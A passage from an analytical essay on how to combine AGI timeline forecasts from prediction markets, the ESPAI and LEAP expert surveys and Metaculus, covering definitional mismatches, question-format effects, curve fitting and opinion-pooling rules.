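Interest on open positions shrinks the gap. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, and Polymarket introduced "holding rewards" on selected long-dated markets in 2025. Both can change their rates and terms, so an analyst should check which ones applied to the contract on the date of the price. If a platform pays 3% and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, the trader forgoes only about 1% a year, and the price range for a belief of 45% narrows to between 43 and 47 cents. Manifold's play money can't earn bank interest, but a trader who locks up mana until the 2030s gives up the chance to bet it on questions that resolve sooner.

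### Why a price has no respondent count or interval

Metaculus gives an expert on a question no more influence than a newcomer who forecasts at the same time. *Metaculus and medians*, an online discussion, quotes a complaint that Metaculus forecasters "can't size" their bets. Prediction markets let people choose how much to bet, so someone with $5,000 at stake can outweigh a hundred people with $10 each.

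The number of traders can't serve as a sample size. People who think the price is about right have no reason to buy, so they aren't counted, while someone who traded once in January and left still is. Trading volume can't serve as one either, because if two people pass the same contract back and forth ten times, the volume grows with each sale but still represents only two opinions.

A single price doesn't give a forecast interval either, because it is only one point on the curve. A price of 45 cents for "by end 2030" is compatible with a median in 2031 or in 2080. The bid-ask spread measures the cost of trading, and the range of prices over the past month measures how much the market moved, but neither shows the range of years in which the event may happen. Only a ladder of contracts with enough different deadlines can show that. An 80% forecast interval needs prices that reach down to about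 10 cents and up to about 90, and the AGI contracts mentioned above don't come close to covering that range.

### Payouts nobody expects to enjoy

Human-level AI might also change how much money is worth to the winner of a bet. A trader who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can't count on spending the payout, and one who expects great abundance may not need it.

Suppose a trader values a dollar after the arrival of human-level AI at k times a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring the cost of locked-up money, the price at which this trader is indifferent between Yes and No is

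kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With q = 45% and k = 0.5, the indifference price is 29 cents, so a market full of such traders would show 29% when all of them believed 45%. The bias can also raise the price. A translator who expects to lose work to AI might buy Yes as insurance, because the payout would arrive when money was short. With k = 1.5 and the same q, the indifference price is 55 cents. Nobody has a good estimate of k for actual traders, so a price corrected for this effect would still be a guess.

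### The case for using markets

Despite these problems, traders can profit by correcting a market's mistakes. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the startup FutureSearch used its AI forecaster to find mispriced contracts on Kalshi. Its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. A developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These profits show that the prices had been wrong, but also that skilled traders now have strong reasons to look for errors.

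Markets can also reveal private information. Drew describes companies rushing to stop employees from betting on the basis of confidential plans. Such bets would make a price more informative, especially for a contract that depends on an announcement by the employer.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 essay, objects that markets and Metaculus cover only a small number of general-interest questions and that their resolution criteria are open to gaming. When a company could call almost any new system AGI, how a contract resolves can depend more on its wording than on the technology.

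The case for markets is strongest when bets settle quickly. FutureSearch's 6% return in about three months would amount to roughly 25% a year if it continued. A trader who can earn that much elsewhere and thinks an event has a 45% chance has no reason to trade a four-year contract on it priced between 18 and 77 cents. The people best able to correct a price for 2030 therefore have the most to lose by waiting for the payout. For a combined timeline, a well-traded contract that expires within a year or so is a useful check on the early part of the curve, provided it covers the same event. The later part has to come from people who state their probabilities directly.

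## Putting forecasts on the same event, question format and date

People who state their probabilities directly have answered questions about different events, in different formats and in different years. These differences can matter more than the weight each pool gets. Whatever the weights, an average of several cumulative probability curves reaches 50% between the earliest and latest dates at which the individual curves do, because every curve is below 50% before the earliest date and above 50% after the latest.

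The newest 50% dates are 2032 for Metaculus's "first general AI system", 2042 for HLMI in ESPAI, and the late 2050s for LEAP's experts, after allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Changing the weights on these forecasts can therefore move the combined date by about 25 years at most. Within ESPAI's 2024 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date by 56 years, from 2042 to 2098.

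### Tasks and occupations

Respondents in every round have put FAOL decades later than HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022, when the FAOL date was 2164, then 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. But an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. One possibility they raise is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". In 2051 the averaged FAOL curve is at 20%, while the HLMI curve is above 50%. As a rough calculation, if the two events were otherwise identical and a disruption would rule both out, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption by 2051 above 60% to produce this difference.

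The questions that came before FAOL may also have made full automation seem harder, by leading these respondents to think about particular jobs. AI Impacts first asked them when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated give this idea little support. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

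Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, although both definitions included an instruction to think of feasibility. Even Sarma and colleagues misread it this way in their report on AGI forecasts, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

Finally, some people doubt that the two events are equivalent. One of LEAP's authors called that view "reasonably disputed" in a reply to Yarrow Bouchard's online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

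### Whether to merge the two

Grace and colleagues report forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) separately. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of the same question and merges the answers. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, so he resamples their answers to give both groups equal weight. His merged curve reaches 50% probability in 2073.

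His main reason for merging the two sets of answers is how people use the results. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either event. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He argues that if readers are going to remember a single number, it should reflect both sets of answers. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already average over two question formats that produce very different dates, so they can't object to averaging as such. Still, he has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement.

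Merging the answers to the two questions makes sense if researchers have one underlying belief about full automation and the two wordings bias their answers in opposite directions. It makes much less sense if many of them took FAOL to mean adoption, because half of the merged curve would then describe how fast businesses replace their staff. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both questions in random order and leaving out the four named occupations for half of them.

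For now, the merged date depends heavily on an arbitrary weight. With linear interpolation between the published points, averaging the two curves equally gives a 50% date of about 2080, while weighting them by the number of answers (1,714 and 774) gives about 2068. When combining these forecasts with other pools, it is better to use the event that fits the purpose and print the other event's date beside it. Printing both dates also addresses Adamczewski's worry about selective quotation, at least in the analyst's own report.

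### What each event requires

The other pools forecast events that differ from both of ESPAI's.

| Event | Work covered | Standard | Cost | What must exist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, physical ones included | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers | Feasible machines, even if nobody uses them | No one |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation, physical ones included | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers | Feasible machines, even if nobody uses them | No one |
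| AGI (LEAP Wave 8) | Non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of these tasks | Up to five times the human cost | A commercially available system | More than half of the panelists |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | A list of tests, including assembling a model car | A pass on every test | No limit | A single system that passes | Metaculus, using published criteria |

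If one event is strictly easier than another, its probability by any given year must be at least as high as the harder event's. LEAP's AGI looks easier than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work, exempts a tenth of the remaining tasks and allows a higher cost. Yet LEAP's experts expect AGI about fifteen years later than ESPAI's respondents expect HLMI. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most panelists recognise it as AGI, but these conditions would probably add only a few years. Most of the difference must therefore come from who answered and how the organisers asked the questions.

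Adjusting LEAP's forecasts to include physical work would widen the gap between the two pools. Robots that can do all physical work are an extra requirement, so the adjustment would have to move LEAP's dates later.

Metaculus's event is neither strictly easier nor strictly harder than HLMI. It requires some robotics, but 80,000 Hours notes that it doesn't require pursuing goals over long periods or reaching new scientific insights.

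An analyst can deal with these differences in three steps:

1. Write down the target event in one sentence, before looking at the dates.
2. For each pool, note whether its event is the same as the target, easier, harder, or a mixture.
3. Shift a curve only if the same people have forecast both events, so that their answers show the size of the gap. Otherwise leave the curve as it is and state the mismatch. A curve for an easier event can still serve as an upper limit on the same pool's probability of the target.

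Another approach is to select forecasts that already share a definition. In a blog post, FutureSearch compares researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts of roughly the same event, the point at which machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. This approach leaves a much smaller pool, because few people have published such forecasts.

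### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked its timing questions in two formats. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities), and the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). In 2023, the combined fixed-probabilities answers put the 50% date at 2040, and the combined fixed-years answers put it at 2057. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the difference comes from the format.

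The effect is also visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answers that Adamczewski reports.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
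| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for the probability within 20 years answered 30%. The same pattern appears for single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median answer among respondents given fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those asked to name a year gave an earlier one.

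Earlier rounds showed the same effect, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate. They give both equal weight, which produces the 2047 date. Equal weighting assumes that the two formats distort answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. If people express their real beliefs when they name years, 2047 is seven years too late, and if they do so when they name probabilities, it is ten years too early. If both formats push answers the same way, the true average belief lies outside the range from 2040 to 2057.

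Equal weighting is safer for measuring change. If each round uses the same mix of formats, comparing two rounds largely cancels out a constant distortion. The drop between 2022 and 2023 was also too large for the format to explain, since even the format that gave the later date in 2023 produced a result of 34 years, less than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

An analyst combining ESPAI with another pool should match the question formats if possible. A panel that asked only for years is best matched with the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI, which can be separated out using the released 2023 answers. Metaculus forecasters draw a whole curve, so neither half is a clear match, and the equal mix is a reasonable default, with 2040 and 2057 shown as the range that the format alone can produce. Portfolio's report on the 2024 round doesn't give separate dates for the two formats, so the size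 of the effect in the newest data is unknown.

Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to question format. Bouchard cites a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard thinks this problem is specific to eliciting low probabilities. If so, it should be less serious for a 50% date, but it could still affect the first few years of a timeline curve, where probabilities are often only a few percent.

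### Forecasting an event or a panel's verdict

The answer to LEAP's Wave 8 question depends on a majority verdict from the panel, so the Forecasting Research Institute can score the forecasts without deciding what counts as AGI. But panelists had to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology's progress.

The disputed 23% for rapid AI progress shows how easily a share of panelists can be confused with a probability. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute's report presented the average answer as the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario.

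These are three different quantities. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, illustrates this with a respondent who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

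0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

The share of panelists who choose "rapid" is a different quantity again. Suppose she expects 86% of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The average share she expects is 35%, which is her best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the same belief about AI would make her best answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

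Bouchard compares the mistake to misreading an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning may be 80% or 90%, and it can't be worked out from the predicted share alone.

The institute accepted the criticism, and by 2 December 2025 it had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design because a question about the panel can be scored, and because it separates what stubborn individuals believe from what they expect their peers to say. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. These are fair points about the report as a whole, and the corrected text describes the question accurately, but the 23% still isn't usable in a timeline because nobody can tell which question each person answered. titotal suspects that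 many panelists answered the question they expected to see, and one superforecaster has said that he did.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because it asks for a real probability. To convert it into a probability that AGI exists, let q be the probability of a majority verdict, h the chance of that verdict if AGI exists, and f the chance of it if AGI doesn't. The probability p that AGI exists is then

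p = (q − f) / (h − f)

For q = 80%, h = 95% and f = 10%, p is 82%. With h = 90% and f = 20%, p is 86%. The correction is small for reasonable values, but nobody asked panelists for h and f, so it's best to use the published 80% and describe the event as "most panelists agree that AGI exists". If panelists take two years to recognize AGI, the dates will be two years later than its arrival.

### Forecasts made at different times

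Forecasters can't take account of evidence that appears after they answer. While LEAP Wave 8 was open, METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened less than three weeks earlier. Panelists who answered in April didn't know about this result, and ESPAI's respondents had answered sixteen months before the wave opened. The relevant date is that of the fieldwork, which can be long before publication. Portfolio notes that ESPAI's newest data were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

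The simplest option is to leave the old forecast unchanged, which assumes that the same people would give about the same calendar dates today. If the curve puts probability on years that have passed without the event, as old Metaculus curves do, it still needs one correction.

**Dropping an old forecast** assumes that it has nothing to add to the newer ones. This is reasonable when much has changed since. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048 of an event that, according to 80,000 Hours, had the same definition as Metaculus's. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance by November 2027. Dropping ESPAI's 2024 round is harder to justify, because it would remove the largest recent survey of AI researchers.

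An analyst can also **reduce the weight with age**, for instance by halving it every H months:

weight ∝ 2^(−age / H)

ESPAI's newest answers are about 17 months older than LEAP's. If the two pools would otherwise count equally, H = 12 gives ESPAI 27% of the weight and H = 24 gives it 38%. This method assumes that old opinions become less reliable without moving in any particular direction. But ESPAI's dates have been getting earlier, and reducing its weight makes the combined date later because LEAP's experts expect AGI later. The adjustment may therefore move the result in the opposite direction from how ESPAI's respondents have changed their minds since they answered.

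**Shifting by the trend between rounds** is meant to estimate what the earlier respondents would say now. The result depends on which rounds the analyst chooses. The table starts from the 2042 date and extends each trend by 22 months, from December 2024 to October 2026.

| Rounds used | Movement of the 50% date | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier in 6 years | 2042 |
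| 2016 to 2024 | 19 years earlier in about 8½ years | 2038 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier in 14 months | 2034 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 18 years earlier in 28 months | 2028 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier in 14 months | 2022 |

The last row puts the 50% date before the survey took place. A better version shrinks the remaining time by a constant proportion, so it never falls below zero. Between 2023 and 2024, the time until the 50% date fell from about 24 years to 18, a drop of a quarter in 14 months. At that pace, it would be about 11½ years in October 2026, which puts the 50% date in 2038. Using the faster drop between 2022 and 2023, from 37 years to 24, puts it in 2036.

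Both versions assume that opinion kept moving in the same direction after the survey. Metaculus provides a partial check because its forecasters can update at any time. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its "first general" median moved later by three months. AI researchers' views may have changed differently, but a shifted ESPAI date is partly the analyst's estimate of what those researchers now think.

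A combination made today should therefore use the 2042 date unchanged in its main result, labeled "December 2024". Recalculating with 2038, and again without ESPAI, shows whether the forecast's age affects the result.

### When to refuse to combine

Some forecasts cannot be included in the calculation because no adjustment based on current evidence can turn them into forecasts of human-level AI. One example is a predicted share of panelists, which is not a probability of arrival. Another is a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, which depends on that company's choice of words.

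For each remaining doubtful forecast, the analyst can calculate the combined 50% date with the forecast as published, with each adjustment that seems defensible, and without the forecast. ESPAI's two question formats produce dates 17 years apart for the same event, which provides a rough limit for how far these results may differ. If the treatment of one forecast moves the combined date by more than 17 years, that forecast should appear separately.

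By this rule, LEAP can be combined with ESPAI's HLMI forecast, with a note that LEAP leaves out physical work. The combined date stays between 2042 and the late 2050s whatever the weights. FAOL can't be included, because giving it equal weight in the 2023 data moves the date from 2047 to about 2080, and nobody yet knows whether the 33-year shift comes from a different event or different wording.

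## Turning published figures into full probability curves

ESPAI's HLMI forecast and LEAP's AGI forecast are similar enough to combine, but their published figures aren't directly comparable. Grace and colleagues give the years in which ESPAI's 2023 curve reaches 10% and 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives LEAP's 25%, 50% and 75% years, and only for the case in which AGI arrives before 2100. An analyst can average the two forecasts' probabilities for the same year or their years for the same probability. Averaging ESPAI's 10% year (2027) with LEAP's 25% year (2039) gives 2033, but that date doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The analyst therefore needs a full curve for each forecast to fill in the missing points.

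The same problem arises within ESPAI, because half of the respondents named years and the other half named probabilities. Adamczewski points out that an analyst can merge the two halves only after turning every answer into a full probability curve.

### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three answers was a gamma distribution. Gamma distributions start at zero on the day of the survey and have a long right tail. The density t years after the survey is proportional to

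t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

The shape k controls how skewed the distribution is, and the scale θ stretches or shrinks the time axis. Let F(t) be the cumulative probability and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the respondent's probabilities for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃. Least-squares fitting chooses the k and θ that minimise

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A respondent whose three answers matched the survey's medians for HLMI would give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% for the same periods.

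Other answers fit much worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. A gamma curve that passes through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years must reach 90% at about 53 years. If the respondent had put the 90% point at 150 years, no gamma curve would match all three answers.

Adamczewski found a real case of this kind. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, so it almost ruled out a wait of more than 150 years, which the respondent had given a 10% chance. In the worst fits he examined, the curve matched two points almost exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

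Least squares produces this pattern because it measures errors in percentage points. Raising a 90% answer to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, about the same as raising a 50% answer to 60%. Since no curve can exceed 100%, a curve that is too high at the 90% answer can never add more than 0.01 there, so least squares overshoots that answer to match the other two points.

### Better fits and why they hardly matter in a large survey

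Adamczewski recommends replacing squared error with log loss, which adds up the following quantity over the three points:

−[p × ln F(t) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − F(t))]

Log loss penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not. Compared with a perfect fit, a curve that gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90% adds more than 25 times as much loss as one that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Log-loss fits therefore spread the error across the three points instead of missing one badly, although a gamma curve still can't match them all.

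A more flexible curve can pass through all three points. Adamczewski's preferred version does this smoothly, using interpolation. His method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves, so others can check his results. Anyone without his software can join the points with straight lines, which also matches every answer but puts a kink at each point.

Adamczewski estimates that least squares fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Using log loss or the flexible curves instead doesn't noticeably change the combined ESPAI curve, and he found no large effect from other standard distributions. The choice between the mean and the median of the fitted curves matters far more. He says he doesn't fully understand why the bad fits have so little effect, though most fits were acceptable. Averaging also helps explain it, because if 15% of the curves were 10 percentage points too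 high in a given year and the rest were right, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

An analyst who combines three pools can't rely on this averaging, because an error of 10 percentage points in one pool's curve moves an equally weighted average by more than 3 percentage points. A curve that passes through every published point is therefore safer for published summaries.

Some analysts fit gamma curves to summaries. Atkinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted one to each forecast in a literature review by the research organisation Epoch and then combined the curves. The combined curve reached 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104, and he called it "pretty similar" to the review's own combination. He also changed the combining rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gamma curves. Because his curve puts some probability on years that have now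 passed, anyone reusing it would have to remove that probability, as with an old Metaculus curve.

### "Never" and other very late answers

A gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 30 years and a 50% chance within 100, and answers "never" when asked when the chance will reach 90%. Grace and colleagues would enter "never" as 100 million years. The least-squares curve then matches the first two answers but not the third, and reaches 99% after a little over 400 years.

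They report that their results were insensitive to the choice of 100 million. That makes sense for the dates people usually quote, because moving this person's 90% point from 100 million years to a billion barely changes their curve before 2100. But this insensitivity doesn't make the far end of the combined curve trustworthy. For FAOL, Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date depends heavily on the tails of the fitted curves, since the median respondent who named years put the 90% point only 100 years away.

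Very late answers can also be misunderstandings. Some people wrote a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues corrected this by subtracting 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000, so they would count an intended answer of 2,500 years as 477.

A better curve for someone who allows for "never" has a ceiling:

F(t) = q × G(t)

Here q is the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is the probability that it has happened by year t if it happens at all. ESPAI didn't ask for q, and three answers are too few to determine q along with the shape and scale of G. The practical solution is to stop the combined curve at a fixed year, such as 2100 or 2200, and report the remaining probability as "later or never".

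The HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption, and removing that condition would also lower the curve. If there were a 10% chance that a disruption ruled out HLMI by 2047, and that chance didn't depend on how fast AI was otherwise advancing, the 50% probability for that year would fall, but not below 45%. Nobody asked the respondents how likely such a disruption is, so analysts usually keep the published curve and state the condition.

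### Lining up intervals of different widths

Publications may report the middle 50%, 80% or 90% of a forecast. An analyst can compare these intervals by treating each end as a point on a cumulative probability curve. The ends are the 25% and 75% points for a 50% interval, the 10% and 90% points for an 80% interval, and the 5% and 95% points for a 90% interval. This assumes that the interval leaves equal probability on each side, which is worth checking.

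A common way to convert one confidence interval into another is to assume the forecast follows a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve, and multiply the interval's width by a constant. For a normal distribution, the 80% interval is 1.52 times as wide as the 60% interval. ESPAI's 2023 HLMI curve can be used to test this shortcut. Adamczewski gives the curve's 20% and 80% points as 2031 and 2110, and Grace and colleagues give its 10% point as 2027. The table shows what three versions of the shortcut predict from the 20%, 50% and 80% points.

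| Method | 10% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the whole interval, centred on the median | 1987 | 2107 |
| Widen each side of the median separately | 2023 | 2143 |
| Widen each side separately, using the logarithm of the years remaining | 2027 or 2028 | 2194 |
| Published curve | 2027 | Not stated |

The usual shortcut gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 1987, thirty-six years before the survey. It also puts the 90% point three years before the published 80% point, which is impossible. Widening each side separately avoids that contradiction but still puts the 10% point in the survey year.

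Using logarithms works better because it multiplies the time remaining by a ratio instead of adding years. In 2023, the 20% point was 8 years away and the median was 24 years away, a ratio of 3. Raising 3 to the power 1.52 gives about 5.3, which puts the 10% point 24/5.3, or about 4.5, years away. That agrees well with the published date, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy at the late end, where the 2194 date is an extrapolation that can't be checked against any published point.

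Converting wide intervals into narrow ones is usually better than the reverse, because it only requires interpolating between known points. For comparison with LEAP or Metaculus, ESPAI's middle 50% runs from about 2034 to 2100 if straight lines join the 20%, 50% and 80% points, or from 2033 to 2090 with the logarithmic method. The choice of method mainly affects the late end. The straight line probably puts it too late, because the real curve flattens between 2047 and 2110 and so rises faster at the start of that period.

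### Borrowing a shape

When a forecast has only a median, such as the 2042 date that Portfolio gives for ESPAI's newest round, the shape of its probability curve has to come from another source. The obvious one is the 2023 curve.

Shrinking the time remaining on the 2023 curve, as in the trend adjustment for old forecasts, is better than moving the whole curve five years earlier, which would put its 10% point in 2022, before anyone answered the new round. The time to the median fell by a quarter between the two rounds, so every other point should also be three quarters as far away. The 10% point moves from 4 years away to 3, the 20% point from 8 to 6, and the 80% point from 87 to about 65. Counting from 2024, this gives 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 80% by 2089.

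Only the 2042 figure comes from the new survey. The others depend on the assumption that every point on the curve moved earlier by the same proportion, which wasn't true of the previous change. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% point moved 13 years earlier, but the 10% point moved only two, from 2029 to 2027.

### Converting LEAP's conditional years

LEAP's panelists did state a ceiling, and the median expert put it at 80%, so q = 0.8. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

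| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve therefore crosses 50% halfway between its 40% point in 2050 and its 60% point in 2065. Assuming a straight line between them, the overall median is 2057 or 2058, not the 2050 that a reader might copy from the institute's summary. The middle 50% changes even more, from 2039–2065 on the conditional curve to about 2042–2091 on the overall curve, which is almost twice as wide. The overall curve has no 90% point because it stops at 80% in 2099.

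Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability as the experts, but their conditional median was 2047, three years earlier. Their overall curve is at 40% in 2047 and 80% in 2099, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2060. That would put their overall median later than the experts', which is an artefact of having so few points. Moving the experts' curve three years earlier instead gives a median of 2054 or 2055.

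Probabilities for the early years depend just as much on the choice of curve. A straight line from zero in 2026 to the experts' 20% in 2039 gives about a 6% chance by 2030, while assuming that the logarithm of the years remaining is normally distributed gives about 2%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that its fitted curves may be less reliable below the 25% point and above the 75% point, where panelists gave no answers.

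### The trouble with multiplying medians

The conversion also multiplies medians from separate questions, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The table shows two invented panels of three people. In both, the median chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance of AGI by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, is 50%. The conversion therefore gives a 40% chance by 2050 for both panels.

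| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first person | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Panel A, second person | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel A, third person | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Panel B, first person | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Panel B, second person | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel B, third person | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The median overall chance is 47.5% in Panel A and 25% in Panel B. The conversion would be exact if panelists who think AGI is more likely always expect it sooner, because the same panelist would then give the median answer to both questions. A pattern close to this seems plausible for LEAP, but we can't confirm it from the published medians.

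An analyst with the individual answers could avoid the problem by fitting a curve to each panelist's conditional years, multiplying it by that person's chance of AGI before 2100, and then combining the results. The panel's researchers used a similar method for questions in its first three waves. They fitted a beta distribution to each person's answers when the quantity had both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution when it had only one. LEAP's conditional dates must fall between the survey and 2100, so a beta distribution would be the natural choice.

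Those fits minimised errors in the forecast quantity rather than in probability. For dates, this would have the opposite weakness to ESPAI's method. An error of 20 years at the 75% point would count a hundred times as much as an error of 2 years at the 25% point, so a late third answer could pull the curve away from the earlier ones.

Individual answers would also capture the disagreement between experts that medians leave out. A curve built from the median 25%, 50% and 75% years describes something like a typical expert's uncertainty, whereas ESPAI's averaged curve also includes differences between respondents. In LEAP's first three waves, differences between panelists accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts on questions that let them express uncertainty. If the same were true of the AGI question, a curve containing only individual uncertainty would have about 70% of the full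 curve's standard deviation. LEAP's converted curve is therefore probably too narrow to compare directly with ESPAI's.

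## Choosing a rule for combining the curves

Once every forecast is a full probability curve, an analyst still has to choose how to combine them, and this choice can halve or double the width of the combined forecast interval. The effect can be illustrated with two invented forecasts, given equal weight. The early forecast is a normal curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, so its 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2041. The late forecast is a normal curve centred on 2055 with a standard deviation of 10 years, giving an 80% interval from about 2042 to 2068. Real timeline curves have longer right tails, but normal curves keep the arithmetic short.

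| Rule | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2041.7 | 2063 | 33 years |
| Averaging years | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | 19 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2034 | 2041.7 | 2048 | 14 years |
| Logarithmic pool of densities | 2031 | 2039 | 2047 | 16 years |

The medians lie within six years of each other, but the widest interval is more than twice as wide as the narrowest. Two other rules, the median curve and trimming, need at least three forecasts.

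### The rules and what they preserve

To **average probabilities**, the analyst takes the mean height of the curves at each year:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The weights w add up to 1. By 2045 the early forecast gives 98% and the late one 16%, so with equal weights the combined probability is 57%. Statisticians call this rule the linear opinion pool, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it as the prevalent method. It is the only one of the six rules that also averages the forecasts' probabilities for any single period. The early forecast gives a 16% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2050, the late one gives 24%, and the combined curve gives 20%. The combined curve keeps both peaks, near 2035 and 2055, with a dip around 2047.

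To **average years**, the analyst takes the mean of the dates at which the curves reach the same probability p:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

The 10% points here are 2028.6 and 2042.2, which average 2035.4. S. B. Vincent proposed this method in 1912, according to *Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts* (Busetti, 2017). *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that if every curve is a shifted or stretched copy of the same base curve, the combined curve is too. The result here is another normal curve, centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 7.5 years.

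That curve peaks almost exactly where the averaged probabilities dip. If the two forecasters had read the same evidence and made unrelated errors, 2045 would be a sensible compromise. But if one thinks current methods will soon be enough and the other thinks a breakthrough is still missing, then one of them is probably about right, and 2045 represents neither view. The early forecaster, for example, gives only a 2% chance of arrival after 2045.

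The **geometric mean of odds** starts from the odds of arrival by each year, p/(1 − p), and multiplies them:

F/(1 − F) = [F₁/(1 − F₁)]^w₁ × … × [Fₙ/(1 − Fₙ)]^wₙ

In 2041.7 the early forecast gives odds of about 10 to 1 and the late one gives 1 to 10. These cancel out, so the geometric mean of odds gives the same median as averaging the probabilities. Away from the median, it is much more sensitive to confident forecasts. Adamczewski compares predictions of 1% and 10% with predictions of 0.1% and 10%. The average probability barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

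In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives a reason to prefer odds. The logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so averaging log-odds gives the belief of someone who has seen evidence of average strength.

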